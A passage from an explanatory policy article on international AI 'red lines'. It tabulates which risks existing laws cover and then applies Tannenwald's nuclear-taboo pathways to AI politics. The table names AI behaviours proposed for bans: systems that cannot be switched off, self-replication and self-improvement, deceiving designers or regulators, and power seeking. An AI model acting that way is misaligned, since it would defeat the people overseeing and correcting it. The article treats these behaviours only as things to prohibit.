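| Mass surveillance and social scoring | EU bans on particular practices, with exceptions | UNESCO recommendation |
| Superhuman persuasion | EU ban on some manipulation, whatever the system's skill | None |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Only the general laws of war | 163 states want negotiations |
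| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Older weapons treaties | One prohibition in the study, which may or may not be binding |
| Cyberattacks | Ordinary laws against hacking, but no ban on the ability | None |
| Systems that nobody can switch off | New South Wales, for its own agencies | Several calls for human control |
| Replication and self-improvement | New South Wales, for its own agencies and only for replication | None |
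| Deceiving designers or regulators | None | Emirati ethics documents, on deceiving people in general |
| Power seeking | None | None |

The lines near the top mostly restrict people, while those near the bottom restrict AI systems. Governments know how to punish a company for scraping photographs, but they have little experience forbidding one from developing an AI capability. The companies most likely to develop such capabilities are also in two competing countries.

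### Tannenwald's pathways

Tannenwald traces the nuclear taboo to societal pressure, power politics, individual leaders and repetition. AI has rough counterparts to all four, but most are weak.

Public pressure is growing among politicians and experts. According to Gill, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on superintelligence. But no one has organised a petition on the scale of the Stockholm Appeal against nuclear weapons, and the largest coalition, Stop Killer Robots, works on only one of the proposed lines.

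Power politics mostly discourages governments from accepting the red lines. The Soviet Union could gain by turning the world against nuclear weapons because the West relied on them more than the Soviets did. American companies lead in AI, but McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, China has little reason to stigmatise a technology in which it hopes to take the lead. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview described tighter limits on the chips China can buy.

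Guterres, Mottley and Macron have all used their political influence to promote AI safety, but none of them controls a frontier AI system. The leaders who mattered most in Tannenwald's history, such as Truman and Eisenhower, could have ordered a nuclear attack. Their nearest counterparts today are Trump, Xi and a few executives. Trump calls AI "almost completely good" and adds that "we have to watch it". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November against a "handover" of society to AI, though The Brussels Times counts the head of Meta among those who want to press ahead at full speed.

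Two American presidents have now told Xi that humans should make the gravest military decisions, and each repetition makes it a little more awkward for a successor to disagree. Repeated use may be weakening the line on autonomous weapons, because armies are gaining practice with them while diplomats discuss whether to negotiate. Liao expects AI mistakes to keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". By then, armies may be in the habit of using these weapons.
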